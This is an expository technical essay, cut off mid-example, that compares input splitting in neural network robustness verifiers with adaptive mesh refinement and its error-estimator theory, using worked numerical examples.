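# Adaptive mesh refinement as a guide to splitting input regions in neural network verification

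## How a verifier proves robustness by splitting the input region

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a network gives acceptable outputs for every input in some region. When a proof fails on the whole region, most of today's leading verifiers split the region into smaller parts and try each part separately. Numerical analysts use a similar procedure, called adaptive mesh refinement, to compute approximate solutions to differential equations, and they have a mature theory of where to split and when to stop. Because the two procedures are similar, that theory might also guide a verifier.

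### The claim to prove

A feedforward network passes numbers through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant to get its pre-activation z, and applies an activation function to z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network's outputs are piecewise linear functions of its inputs, and their slopes change only where some neuron switches on or off.

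A classifier outputs a score for each possible answer and selects the highest-scoring one. An adversarial input is a slightly altered copy of a correctly classified input that makes the network change its answer. The margin m(x) is the correct answer's score at input x minus the highest score among the other answers. The network is robust on a region if m is positive throughout it.

The region is usually a box, meaning that each input coordinate ranges over its own interval. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a network as δ-locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most δ. Those inputs fill a box B with sides of length 2δ, and the verifier has to prove

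m(x) > 0 for every x in B.

Any input in B with a zero or negative margin is a counterexample that refutes the claim. If the correct answer has several rivals, the verifier can bound the score difference against each one separately. The proof is complete when the verifier has shown that all the differences are positive.

Testing individual inputs cannot prove robustness, because a box contains infinitely many points and the margin may dip below zero between two tested points. Katz and colleagues make this argument about ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faulty behaviour at the inputs in between. Even a determined search for failures can miss them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025)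 describes SoundnessBench, a problem set that consists entirely of false claims, some with counterexamples planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. A verifier that reports a proof on any of these problems probably has a bug.

A verifier could in principle check every case exactly, since each ReLU is either on or off and the network is linear once all of them are fixed. But n neurons give up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. In practice, verifiers accept loose bounds because they are quick to compute.

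### From intervals to a certified lower bound

A certified lower bound L(B) is a computed number that provably does not exceed the smallest margin on the box B. If L(B) is positive, every margin in the box is positive, and the proof for B is done. If L(B) is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the box may contain a counterexample or the bound may be too low.

The most direct way to get such a bound is interval arithmetic, which carries lower and upper limits for every quantity through the network. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) show where it loses precision in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. For example, suppose a network computes 2x and −x in two neurons and adds them, with x between 0 and 1. The true output is x, which lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic adds [0, 2] and [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 2], because it treats the two neurons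 as independent when both depend on the same x.

The paper's larger example is a toy controller for a drone. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the angle y of approach, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output, a steering angle, is the first minus the second. The steering angle must never exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] for the first neuron and [5, 11] for the second, so the output range is [0, 22] and the proof fails. An output of 22 is impossible, however, because it would need x = 6 and y = 5 at the first neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 at the second, and both neurons receive the same input. Subtracting the formulas instead of the intervals gives x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16, so the requirement holds.

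Linear relaxation keeps track of such dependences in networks where the neurons do switch. It replaces each activation function by a straight line below it and another above it. Suppose the verifier already knows that a neuron's pre-activation z stays between l and u over the box. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0, so no approximation is necessary. For the case l < 0 < u, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, use the lines

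αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at heights 0 and u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Every α in the range is valid, but some give a much better final bound than others, so α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes by gradient ascent.

The verifier then works backward from the output. The margin against a given rival is a linear combination of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a neuron has a positive coefficient in that combination, the verifier substitutes the neuron's lower line, and where the coefficient is negative it substitutes the upper line, so that each substitution can only lower the total. The result is linear in the pre-activations of that layer, which are themselves linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the two substitutions layer by layer leads back to the inputs and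 gives

m(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in B,

where the vector a and the number b depend on the box. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to write down. If c is the centre of the box and wᵢ its width along input i, then

L(B) = a·c + b − ½(|a₁|w₁ + |a₂|w₂ + …).

The verifier computes the limits l and u by applying the same procedure to the part of the network that ends at the neuron in question. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

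A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how a true claim can escape this method. Let

m(x) = 1.25 + 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(3x), with x between −1 and 1.

The margin is 1.25 for negative x and 1.25 − x for positive x, so its smallest value is 0.25 and the network is robust. The relaxation replaces ReLU(x), which has a positive coefficient, with its lower bound αx, and ReLU(3x), which has a negative coefficient, with its upper bound 1.5x + 1.5. This gives m(x) ≥ (2α − 1.5)x − 0.25. The best choice, α = 0.75, gives L(B) = −0.25, so no slope α proves that the network is robust, even though it is. Interval arithmetic gives a weaker bound of −1.75.

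The verifier now cuts the box at x = 0. On the left half, both neurons are off and the bound is exactly 1.25. On the right half, both are on, the margin is 1.25 − x, and the bound is exactly 0.25. Both bounds are positive, so both halves pass. This example is easy because the cut falls where both neurons switch. In a network with hundreds of neurons, no single cut can do that for all of them.

### Branch and bound

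Branch and bound repeats this manoeuvre until nothing is left to prove. The verifier keeps a list of boxes that it has not yet proved safe, which at the start holds only the original region. In the form that Li and colleagues describe, each round has four steps:

1. **Bound.** Take a batch of boxes from the list and compute L(B) for each.
2. **Discard.** Drop every box with a positive bound, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
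3. **Search for a counterexample.** In the boxes that remain, look for an actual input with zero or negative margin. If one turns up, stop: the claim is false.
4. **Split.** Cut each remaining box in two along one input axis and put both halves on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the discarded boxes cover the whole region and the claim holds. If time runs out first, the result is inconclusive. The search for a counterexample usually uses projected gradient descent, which starts from many inputs at once, takes small steps that reduce the margin, and moves any input that leaves the box back into it. α,β-CROWN begins with such a search over the whole region, then tries a single bound without splitting, and enters the loop only if both are inconclusive. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

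The search can end the loop early by finding a counterexample, but it plays no part in the proof. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another because of floating-point rounding, and they scored the 2025 competition twice, once with zero tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. α,β-CROWN won that competition, and the strongest entrants had largely converged on linear bounds with branch and bound.

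Splitting works because the relaxation improves as boxes shrink. Smaller boxes usually bring the limits l and u closer together. The upper line lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|), so halving both limits halves the gap. Many neurons also stop changing sign within the box, which makes their relaxation exact. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) proves that, for plain interval arithmetic, the excess width is at most γ times the width of the box. The excess width is the width of the computed output interval minus that of the true output range, and γ is the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, times a factor that equals 1 for ReLU networks. If the smallest margin in the region is a positive number μ, boxes narrower than μ/γ are certain to pass, so the loop must finish. However,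 γ multiplies one norm per layer and can be enormous, so this guarantee may require boxes so small that there are far too many to compute.

How quickly the loop finishes depends partly on which cut the verifier makes, which the loop's definition leaves open. For the drone controller of Wang and colleagues, interval arithmetic gives [2, 20] after one bisection of the range of the angle y, which proves the requirement. Bisecting the range of the distance x instead gives [1, 21], and the proof still fails. α,β-CROWN offers several rules for choosing the axis. Some verifiers can also split on a neuron instead of an input, treating its on and off states as separate cases. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes both kinds of split and notes that a heuristic makes the selection.

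The other choice is which box to work on. Xiang and colleagues split a box only if its output interval touches the unsafe set, which produces small boxes where the outputs are near that set and large ones elsewhere. On a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers, their method finished with 4,095 boxes, while an earlier method with a uniform grid had used 111,556. For a model of a robot arm, the counts were 15 and 729. The uniform method was also designed to tightly estimate the full set of possible outputs, which is harder than showing that they avoid one unsafe set, so not all of the saving comes from better placement. The splitting rule identifies the boxes that need more work but doesn't rank them, and the published algorithm merely selects "an element" from the list. The loop in the α,β-CROWN tutorial takes boxes off a stack, so the order depends more on how the boxes are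 stored than on which one is best to split.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Many experiments on input splitting use the neural networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft nearby. The system originally used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was difficult to accommodate on certified avionics hardware. The networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes in total, were a candidate to replace it. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle at which it lies, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time and five previous advisories, and each takes the other five quantities as inputs. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five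 outputs, one for each advisory: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, so the signs in the margin are reversed.

Cutting boxes along the axes is practical with five inputs, but less so with the thousands of pixels in an image. Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties, for example that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex, a solver that splits on neurons, took 394,517 seconds to check the first property across 41 networks and timed out on four more. They found a real violation of another property. They also tested robustness around five input points and found that the running time could rise steeply with the size of the box. For one of these points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for δ = 0.1.

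Running times on the benchmark have fallen sharply, but the number of boxes is still in the millions for networks of 300 neurons. In the 2025 competition, the benchmark comprised 186 combinations of property and network, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that α,β-CROWN proved 138 of them in a total of 280.51 seconds, using 7,154,387 boxes. They add a step that reuses the linear bound a·x + b from a box that failed. The part of the box where this bound is positive is already safe, so the verifier can trim it away before continuing. The most thorough version of their method proved 139 combinations using 1,533,068 boxes.

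Researchers still use the ACAS Xu networks as a test case. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, bounds the probability that they violate a property. Results on these networks are evidence about verifiers more than about aircraft, because the networks are an early prototype and the ten properties concern single advisories, not whole flights. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the system is unsafe in closed loop, where each advisory changes the encounter that the next one has to handle.

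### The parallel with adaptive meshes

A program that solves a differential equation by adaptive mesh refinement also begins with a few large cells, computes an approximate solution, and splits some of the cells before computing again. It uses an error estimator to decide which cells to split. The estimator gives each cell a number that can be calculated without knowing the true solution. For many problems, there are theorems about how well such estimators track the true error and how few cells the program will need. A verifier splits boxes instead of cells, computes a certified lower bound instead of an approximate solution, and chooses its splits mostly by heuristics. The question is which parts of the theory also apply to verification, which requires only the sign of the smallest margin rather than an accurate approximation of the margin everywhere.

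## What an error estimator promises in adaptive mesh refinement

The advantage of unequal cells is easiest to see without a differential equation. Suppose a program approximates √x, for x between 0 and 1, by a constant on each of N pieces. The best constant for a piece is halfway between the lowest and highest values of √x on it, so the largest error there is half the rise of √x across the piece. If all the pieces have width 1/N, the largest error is 1/(2√N), on the first piece, where √x rises from 0 to 1/√N. If the k-th piece ends at (k/N)² instead, √x rises by 1/N on every piece and the largest error is 1/(2N). With N = 100, the largest error is 0.05 for equal pieces and 0.005 for unequal ones. Equal pieces would need N = 10,000 to reach 0.005.

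No other choice of 100 pieces gives a smaller error than the graded one, because √x rises by 1 in total and so must rise by 1/N or more on at least one of any N pieces. *Adaptive Finite Element Methods* (Bonito, Canuto and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contrast for any power x^α with α between 0 and 1: the error falls like N^(−α) with equal pieces and like 1/N with graded ones. The graded pieces all have the same error, and numerical analysts aim for this balance when they refine a mesh.

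Choosing those pieces required knowing √x in advance. A program that solves a differential equation does not have the exact solution, so it has to use its approximate solution to work out where the errors are.

### Solve, estimate, mark, refine

The standard test case is Poisson's equation, −Δu = f, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each coordinate direction, f is given, and u is zero on the boundary of the domain. In one dimension it becomes −u″ = f with u(0) = u(1) = 0, and u is the sag of a stretched string under a load f.

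A finite element method divides the domain into cells, which are intervals on a line or, typically, triangles in a plane. The simplest version computes an approximate solution u_h that is continuous on the whole domain and linear on each cell. The values of u_h at the corners of the cells determine it everywhere, so the program only has to solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per interior corner.

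An adaptive program repeats four steps. It solves for u_h on the current mesh, estimates the error in each cell, marks the cells that contribute most, and refines those cells by cutting them into smaller ones. It usually stops when the estimated total error falls below a tolerance.

Babuška and Rheinboldt (1978), in *Error Estimates for Adaptive Finite Element Computations*, gave this loop much of its mathematical basis. They proved that quantities computed separately on small patches of the mesh bound the total error from above and below, up to constants that do not depend on the mesh or the solution. They also argued, heuristically, that a mesh is close to optimal when every cell has about the same error. In one of their tests, the solution was least smooth near x = 0. Five rounds of refinement turned four equal cells into 12, with widths from 1/128 next to x = 0 to 1/4 at the other end.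 A uniform mesh of the finest width would have 128 cells.

### Estimating an error without knowing the solution

The string example shows how such an estimate is possible. For this one-dimensional equation, the finite element method gives exact values at the ends of the cells, so the error e = u − u_h is zero there. Inside each cell, u_h is linear, so its second derivative is zero and −e″ = f.

Let ‖g‖ stand for the square root of the integral of g² over the cell. The usual measure of the error is the energy norm, which on one cell is ‖e′‖, the size of the error's slope. Multiplying −e″ = f by e and integrating by parts shows that ‖e′‖² equals the integral of f·e, which is at most ‖f‖·‖e‖. A function that is zero at both ends of an interval of width h also satisfies ‖e‖ ≤ (h/π)‖e′‖, because it cannot move far from zero without a slope. Combining the two inequalities gives

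‖e′‖ ≤ (h/π)‖f‖.

The program can compute the right-hand side without knowing u. For the constant load f = 1, the estimate is h^(3/2)/π and the true error is h^(3/2)/√12. The ratio of the estimated error to the true error, called the effectivity index, is about 1.10, where 1 would be perfect.

The estimate depends on the residual, the amount by which u_h fails to satisfy the equation. Here the residual is f + u_h″, which is just f. In the plane, the values at the corners are generally no longer exact, and the jumps in slope between neighbouring triangles also count as part of the residual. The residual estimator for linear cells therefore has two terms. For a triangle T of diameter h_T,

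η_T² = h_T²‖f‖² + h_T‖J‖²,

where J is the jump in slope across an edge, the first norm is over the triangle and the second is over those of its edges that lie inside the domain. The number η_T is the triangle's indicator, and the estimator η for the whole mesh is the square root of the sum of all the η_T².

*A posteriori error estimation techniques for non-linear elliptic and parabolic pdes* (Verfürth, 2000) explains where the powers of h_T come from. The energy error is equivalent to the largest effect the residual can have on any test function v of unit size. Finding that maximum exactly would mean solving an infinite-dimensional problem. However, the equations that determine u_h ensure that the residual has no effect on any function the mesh can represent exactly, so one can subtract a nearby mesh function from v without changing the result. The remainder is at most a constant times h_T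 inside a triangle and a constant times √h_T on an edge. Squaring these factors gives the weights in the estimator.

Some estimators compare two numerical solutions instead of using the residual. Berger and Oliger, in *Adaptive Mesh Refinement for Hyperbolic Partial Differential Equations* (1984), treated equations for moving waves and shocks, where the difficult regions travel across the domain. Their program advances the solution by two ordinary time steps, then repeats the calculation in one step with the time step and grid spacing both doubled. For a method of order q, the difference between the two results, divided by 2^(q+1) − 2, approximates the error made in one ordinary step. The program flags every grid point where this estimate exceeds a tolerance and lays finer rectangular grids over clusters of flagged points. The formula assumes a smooth solution, so it is not accurate at a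 shock, but Berger and Oliger still used it because the estimate will probably be large there and so make the program refine in the right place.

### Reliability, efficiency and locality

An estimator that is good enough to guide refinement may thus be a poor measure of the error itself. Verfürth sets three minimum requirements. Reliability means that the estimator gives an upper bound on the error,

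‖u − u_h‖ ≤ C_rel · η,

where the norm is now the energy norm over the whole domain. Efficiency means that it also gives a lower bound,

η ≤ C_eff · (‖u − u_h‖ + osc),

where osc is a correction for fine detail in f. Locality means that the indicators show where in the domain the error lies.

Without reliability, a program could stop while the error was still above the tolerance. An estimator that always returned a million might be reliable, but the program would never stop. Efficiency rules this out, because an efficient estimator can be large only if the error is large or f has fine detail.

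Verfürth compares the product of the constants to a condition number, since a larger product means the estimate determines the size of the error less precisely. For the residual estimator, the constants depend on the smallest angle of the triangles and on the equation. For example, with the equation −εΔu + u = f, the ratio between the upper and lower bounds grows like 1/ε in the standard norm as ε shrinks. Using a norm suited to the equation and adjusting the weights for the residual removes this growth.

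C_rel is often not known precisely. This matters for deciding when to stop refining, but not for choosing which cells to refine, because multiplying every indicator by the same constant leaves their ranking unchanged. Morin, Nochetto and Siebert (2000) point out in *Data Oscillation and Convergence of Adaptive FEM* that their algorithm needs no constants to run, but needs the upper-bound constant to determine when to stop.

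The two bounds also differ in how local they are. A large indicator at an edge means a large error, or fine detail in f, in the two triangles that share that edge. A small indicator does not imply a small error nearby, because the upper bound holds only for the domain as a whole. The error in a cell can come from a mesh that is too coarse somewhere else.

### Detail that the mesh misses

The string example also shows why efficiency needs the extra term. Suppose the load on one cell alternates between +1 and −1 in 100 strips of equal width. The opposing pulls almost cancel, so the string hardly bends and a straight segment approximates it very closely. But ‖f‖, and therefore the estimate, is the same as for a constant load of 1, so the estimate is now about 110 times the true error. More strips would make this ratio larger, so no fixed C_eff could work for every load.

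Morin and colleagues call the missing information data oscillation and define it by

osc² = sum over all cells of h_T²‖f − f_T‖²,

where f_T is the average of f on the cell T. For the alternating load the average is zero, so the oscillation accounts for the whole estimate. For a smooth f, the difference f − f_T shrinks in proportion to the cell's width, so the oscillation usually disappears faster than the error. Morin and colleagues found that it mattered little in their experiments with smooth data, and they suggest that this is why most adaptive programs succeed while ignoring it.

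Oscillation can still stall the loop. In one of their examples, f alternates between +1 and −1 on a checkerboard of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ squares. The positive and negative squares cancel, so the computed solution is exactly zero on each of the first n meshes, even though the program refines every triangle each time. To prevent this, their algorithm measures the oscillation separately and marks extra cells whenever those already marked do not account for enough of it.

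Another remedy is to change the definition of oscillation. Oscillation as defined above can be much larger than the error, which can make an estimator overestimate. Kreuzer and Veeser, in *Convergence of adaptive finite element methods with error-dominated oscillation*, use a form that is never more than a constant times the current error. Bonito and colleagues build on this approach and obtain estimators that are equivalent to the error without a correction term. However, evaluating the oscillation requires additional knowledge of f.

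### Which cells to refine

Once every cell has an indicator, the program has to decide how many to refine. The most popular rule comes from Dörfler, in *A convergent adaptive algorithm for Poisson's equation* (1996). The program picks a number θ between 0 and 1 and marks a smallest set M of cells for which

sum of η_T² over M ≥ θ · (sum of η_T² over all cells).

Some authors state the rule without the squares, so their θ is the square root of the θ used here. The program marks cells in descending order of their indicators until the marked cells satisfy the rule. Suppose eight cells have squared indicators of 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 100. With θ = 0.5 the program marks two cells, and with θ = 0.8 it marks three. If all eight indicators had been equal, it would have marked four cells with θ = 0.5. The program therefore refines few cells when the error is concentrated and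 many when it is spread out. At θ = 1 it refines every cell with a nonzero indicator.

Morin, Siebert and Veeser proved convergence under a general condition on marking that other rules also satisfy. One is the maximum strategy, which marks every cell whose indicator exceeds a fixed fraction of the largest one. However, convergence alone does not guarantee that the error falls quickly.

### What the theorems guarantee

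Dörfler proved that, for linear cells and Poisson's equation in the plane, the energy error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round until it reaches a tolerance chosen in advance. The theorem requires an initial mesh already fine enough for f, and how fine depends on the tolerance. *A convergent adaptive Algorithm for Poisson's Equation* (Endtmayer, 2019), a lecture on Dörfler's paper, gives the further condition that refining a triangle must divide all three of its edges.

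Morin and colleagues removed the requirement on the initial mesh by controlling the oscillation during the loop. They proved that after k rounds the error is at most C₀βᵏ, for some β below 1. A round of refinement does not always reduce the error, though. For example, if f = 1 on a square divided into four triangles that meet at the centre, the computed height at the centre is 1/12. Bisecting every triangle twice gives 16 triangles and four new interior corners, but leaves the computed solution exactly the same. Morin and colleagues avoid this by also placing a new corner inside each refined triangle.

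In the same example the estimator does fall, because the cell diameters in its formula have halved. Cascón, Kreuzer and colleagues (2008), in *Quasi-Optimal Convergence Rate for an Adaptive Finite Element Method*, use this fact to analyse the simplest version of the loop. They consider the combination

‖u − u_h‖² + γη²

for a suitable positive γ, and prove that it shrinks by a constant factor from each round to the next. Mathematicians call this property contraction. Even when one part stalls, the other part keeps the total falling.

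Contraction limits the number of rounds but not the number of cells, since refining everything would also reduce the error. The optimal-rate theorems deal with the number of cells. Let N be the number of cells added to the initial mesh. If the error could fall like N^(−s) with the best possible mesh for each N, then the adaptive program's error also falls like N^(−s), up to a constant factor, even though the program is not given s or the best meshes. Morin and colleagues tested a problem with a crack, near whose tip the solution behaves like the square root of the distance, as in the √x example. Cells of width h at the tip leave an energy error of about √h, so with uniform meshes in the plane the error would fall only like N^(−1/4). With the adaptive meshes it fell like N^(−1/2).

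Carstensen, Feischl and colleagues (2013), in *Axioms of Adaptivity*, reduced the proofs to four conditions on the estimator and the computed solutions:

- Stability: on cells that the program leaves alone, the estimator changes by at most a constant times the change in the computed solution.
- Reduction: on refined cells, the squared estimator falls by a fixed factor, apart from a term that again depends on the change in the solution.
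- Quasi-orthogonality: a relaxed form of Pythagoras' theorem holds, in which the old squared error is roughly the new squared error plus the squared change in the solution.
- Discrete reliability: the change in the solution caused by a refinement is at most a constant times the combined indicators of the refined cells and, at most, a limited number of others.

The last condition implies ordinary reliability. Efficiency is not one of the conditions, and Carstensen and colleagues proved that the estimator converges at the best possible rate without it, provided that θ is small enough. They need efficiency only to extend this result to the true error. They argue that the algorithm uses only the estimator, not the true error, so its behaviour cannot depend on how closely the two agree. An inefficient estimator can therefore lead to a mesh that is optimal for reducing the estimate but wasteful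 for reducing the error.

The theorems also need a geometric result that limits how far refinement spreads. Bisecting one triangle can force the program to bisect its neighbours, so that corners continue to meet corners, and this can set off a long chain of bisections. Bonito and colleagues give the result that, over the whole run, the number of cells added is at most a constant times the number marked.

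The proofs are most complete for linear elliptic equations, which describe steady states such as the sag of a membrane or the flow of heat in equilibrium. Carstensen and colleagues extend them to elasticity, slow viscous flow and a few nonlinear problems. Verfürth wrote in 2000 that error estimation for hyperbolic equations, the kind that Berger and Oliger solved, was still at an early stage. Berger and Oliger could cite a result showing that adaptive refinement converges under strong hypotheses, but not that it converges at the optimal rate. Their own evidence came mainly from experiments, in which adaptive refinement was about as accurate as a uniformly fine grid and took considerably less computation.

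### When only one number matters

Engineers often want a single output, such as the drag on a body, rather than an accurate solution everywhere. In *An optimal control approach to a posteriori error estimation*, Becker and Rannacher (2001) argue that a bound on the energy error is usually little help with such an output. They developed the dual-weighted residual method, which estimates the error in the output directly.

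Take the string again and let the output J(u) be the sag at its midpoint, u(½). The equation is linear, so each part of the load contributes separately. A unit load concentrated at position x moves the midpoint by z(x), where z(x) = x/2 on the left half and (1 − x)/2 on the right. The function z is the solution of the adjoint problem, which in general describes how sensitive the output is to a disturbance at each place. The error in the output is the residual multiplied by z and added up over the domain. As before, the residual has no effect on functions that the mesh can represent, so only the remaining part of z counts. For a general problem, the estimate is

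|J(u) − J(u_h)| ≈ sum over all cells K of ρ_K · ω_K,

where ρ_K is the size of the residual in cell K and the weight ω_K measures how poorly the mesh represents z there.

If the string's mesh has a cell boundary at the midpoint, it represents z exactly and every weight is zero. With f = 1 and only two cells, the computed sag at the midpoint is exactly right, at 1/8, even though the energy error is half the energy norm of u. A program that refined the mesh to reduce the energy error would do a lot of work without improving the computed sag.

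In real problems, z is as unknown as u, so the program has to approximate it. Rannacher, in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, notes that the adjoint problem is always linear, so solving it takes little computation compared with solving a nonlinear original problem. He applies the method to the drag on a cylinder in a channel of viscous fluid. For nonlinear equations, the exact formula for the error also contains a remainder, cubic in the errors of u_h and of the approximate z, which the method neglects. The estimate can therefore be too low, so ≈ cannot be replaced by ≤.

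The optimal-rate theory covers some problems of this type. *Optimal convergence rates for goal-oriented FEM with quadratic goal functional* (Becker, Innerberger and Praetorius, 2020) extends earlier optimal-rate results for linear outputs to a class of quadratic ones. It starts from the linear case, where the output error is at most a constant times the energy error in u multiplied by the energy error in z. If both energy errors fall like N^(−1/2), the output error falls like 1/N.

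### Bounds without unknown constants

Some estimators avoid unknown constants altogether. The string estimate is one, since its constant is 1/π. Functional estimates provide a more general method. For Poisson's equation, let v be any approximation with the correct boundary values and a finite energy norm, and let y be any vector field whose divergence, div y, is square-integrable. Then

‖∇u − ∇v‖ ≤ ‖∇v − y‖ + C‖f + div y‖,

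where ∇ denotes the gradient and C depends only on the domain. For a domain that fits between two parallel lines a distance d apart, C = d/π is large enough. If y is the true gradient ∇u, the second term vanishes and the bound equals the error. A program does not have the true gradient, but it can construct a candidate, for example by smoothing the gradient of v, and then adjust it to lower the bound. A bad choice of y makes the bound loose but never false, much as a bad slope α does in a verifier's linear relaxation.

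The inequality holds however the program obtained v, even if it solved the equations only roughly. In *Functional Approach to A Posteriori Error Estimation for Elliptic Optimal Control Problems*, Gaevskaya, Hoppe and Repin (2007) use estimates of this type to compute upper and lower bounds on the objective in problems where one chooses f to minimise it.

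## Measuring how loose a verification bound is

A failed proof on a box B may mean only that the certified lower bound L(B) is too low. The bound error is μ − L(B), where μ is the smallest true margin on B. The verifier has to estimate this error without μ, since it would not need a bound if it could compute μ. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) notes that researchers had devised many lower bounds but understood much less about how far these fall below the true minimum.

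Two computable quantities might estimate how loose the bound is. One is the distance from L(B) up to the lowest margin a search has found in the box. The other is the slack, which measures how far each neuron's true output lies from the straight line that replaced it.

### The bracket between a bound and an attack

The margin at any input in B is an upper bound on μ. Let U be the lowest margin that an attack or random sampling has found in B. Then L(B) ≤ μ ≤ U, so the bound error is at most U − L(B). This difference is therefore a reliable estimator with a constant of 1, whereas the constant for a residual estimator is often unknown. The input that gives U must lie in B, because a margin from a neighbouring box may be lower than every margin in B, and U − L(B) could then be smaller than the bound error.

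Efficiency is harder to achieve. The effectivity index of the bracket is

(U − L(B)) / (μ − L(B)) = 1 + (U − μ) / (μ − L(B)),

so it depends on the attack's error, U − μ, relative to the bound's. If the two errors are equal, the index is 2. The bracket is efficient with constant C only if the attack's error is at most C − 1 times the bound error, and a typical attack comes with no such guarantee. As boxes shrink and their bounds improve, even a small attack error can come to dominate the bracket.

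Attacks vary a good deal in how close they come to the minimum. *E-Globe* (2026) computes upper bounds by nonlinear optimisation and compares them with those from projected gradient descent on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Gradient descent took about 0.002 seconds per image on average, but its values of U were often more than 0.2 above the minimum. E-Globe's were within 0.005 on all 100 images. Part of the difference may arise because an attack searching for a counterexample can stop at the first one it finds, even if the margin there is well above the minimum. The paper also treats gradient descent as giving no upper bound when it finds no counterexample, although the margin at any input in the box is an upper bound on the minimum.

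Older evidence concerns distances instead of margins. The distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. An attack gives an upper limit on this distance, and a verifier gives a lower limit. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) computed the exact distance for small networks and found that a strong attack often came within 6.6% to 13% of it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) also had exact values, and the best certified lower limit in its comparison could be less than half the true distance. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) had no exact values, but it highlights gaps of 1.5 to 5 times between the two limits. These tests used different networks, but they suggest that before any splitting, most of the gap between the limits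 usually comes from the verifier's bound.

Some verifiers already use the bracket to decide when to stop splitting. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) computes U for every box by projected gradient descent, and keeps splitting while the lowest bound is not positive and U exceeds it by more than one millionth. But the bracket gives only a single number for a whole box. It does not show which part of the network makes the bound loose, so it lacks the locality that makes a finite element estimator useful for refinement.

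### The slack identity

Slack supplies this missing detail. Let Aᵢ be the coefficient of a neuron's output, ReLU(zᵢ), when the verifier's backward pass reaches it. Let rᵢ(zᵢ) be the line that replaces this output: the lower line if Aᵢ is positive, the upper line if it is negative. The replacement lowers the total at input x by

sᵢ(x) = |Aᵢ| · |ReLU(zᵢ(x)) − rᵢ(zᵢ(x))|,

where zᵢ(x) is the neuron's true pre-activation at x. This is the neuron's slack.

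Each line is a function of the neuron's true pre-activation, so every layer's replacements start from exact quantities. The losses therefore add up without interacting, and when the pass reaches the inputs,

m(x) = a·x + b + s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … for every x in B.

The margin exceeds its linear lower bound by exactly the sum of the slacks, S(x), in a network of any depth.

The identity gives bounds on the bound error from both sides. Let x* be the input where the linear bound is lowest and x° an input where the true margin is lowest. At x* the linear bound equals L(B) and the margin is at least μ. At x° the margin equals μ and the linear bound is at least L(B). Hence

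S(x°) ≤ μ − L(B) ≤ S(x*).

The verifier can compute S(x*) but not S(x°), because x° is unknown. S(x*) is also the bracket obtained by evaluating the network once, at x*, and using the margin there as U. Slack therefore divides this bracket, the simplest possible one, into one share for each neuron.

Each share is a local error multiplied by a weight from a backward calculation, as in the dual-weighted residual estimate. The distance between the neuron and its line corresponds to the residual in a cell, and |Aᵢ| corresponds to the adjoint weight. Li and colleagues compare the verifier's backward pass to backpropagation, the usual method for computing a network's gradients, except that the verifier's pass carries linear bounds instead of derivatives.

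The verifier has some advantages here. It gets each Aᵢ exactly while computing L(B), whereas adjoint weights are usually approximations. *Splitting Schemes for ODEs with Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026), for example, approximates them by comparing two interpolations. The slack identity also has no neglected remainder.

### A network with two inputs

The likeness has limits, as a small example shows. Let

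m(x) = 3.25 + 3x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.5), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

Neuron 1 is the one with pre-activation x₁ + 0.5, and neuron 2 is the other. Together they contribute 0 when x₁ is below −0.5 and 1 when it is above 0.5, and their contribution rises linearly in between. The smallest margin is 0.25, at x₂ = −1 and x₁ ≤ −0.5. It is positive, so the network is robust.

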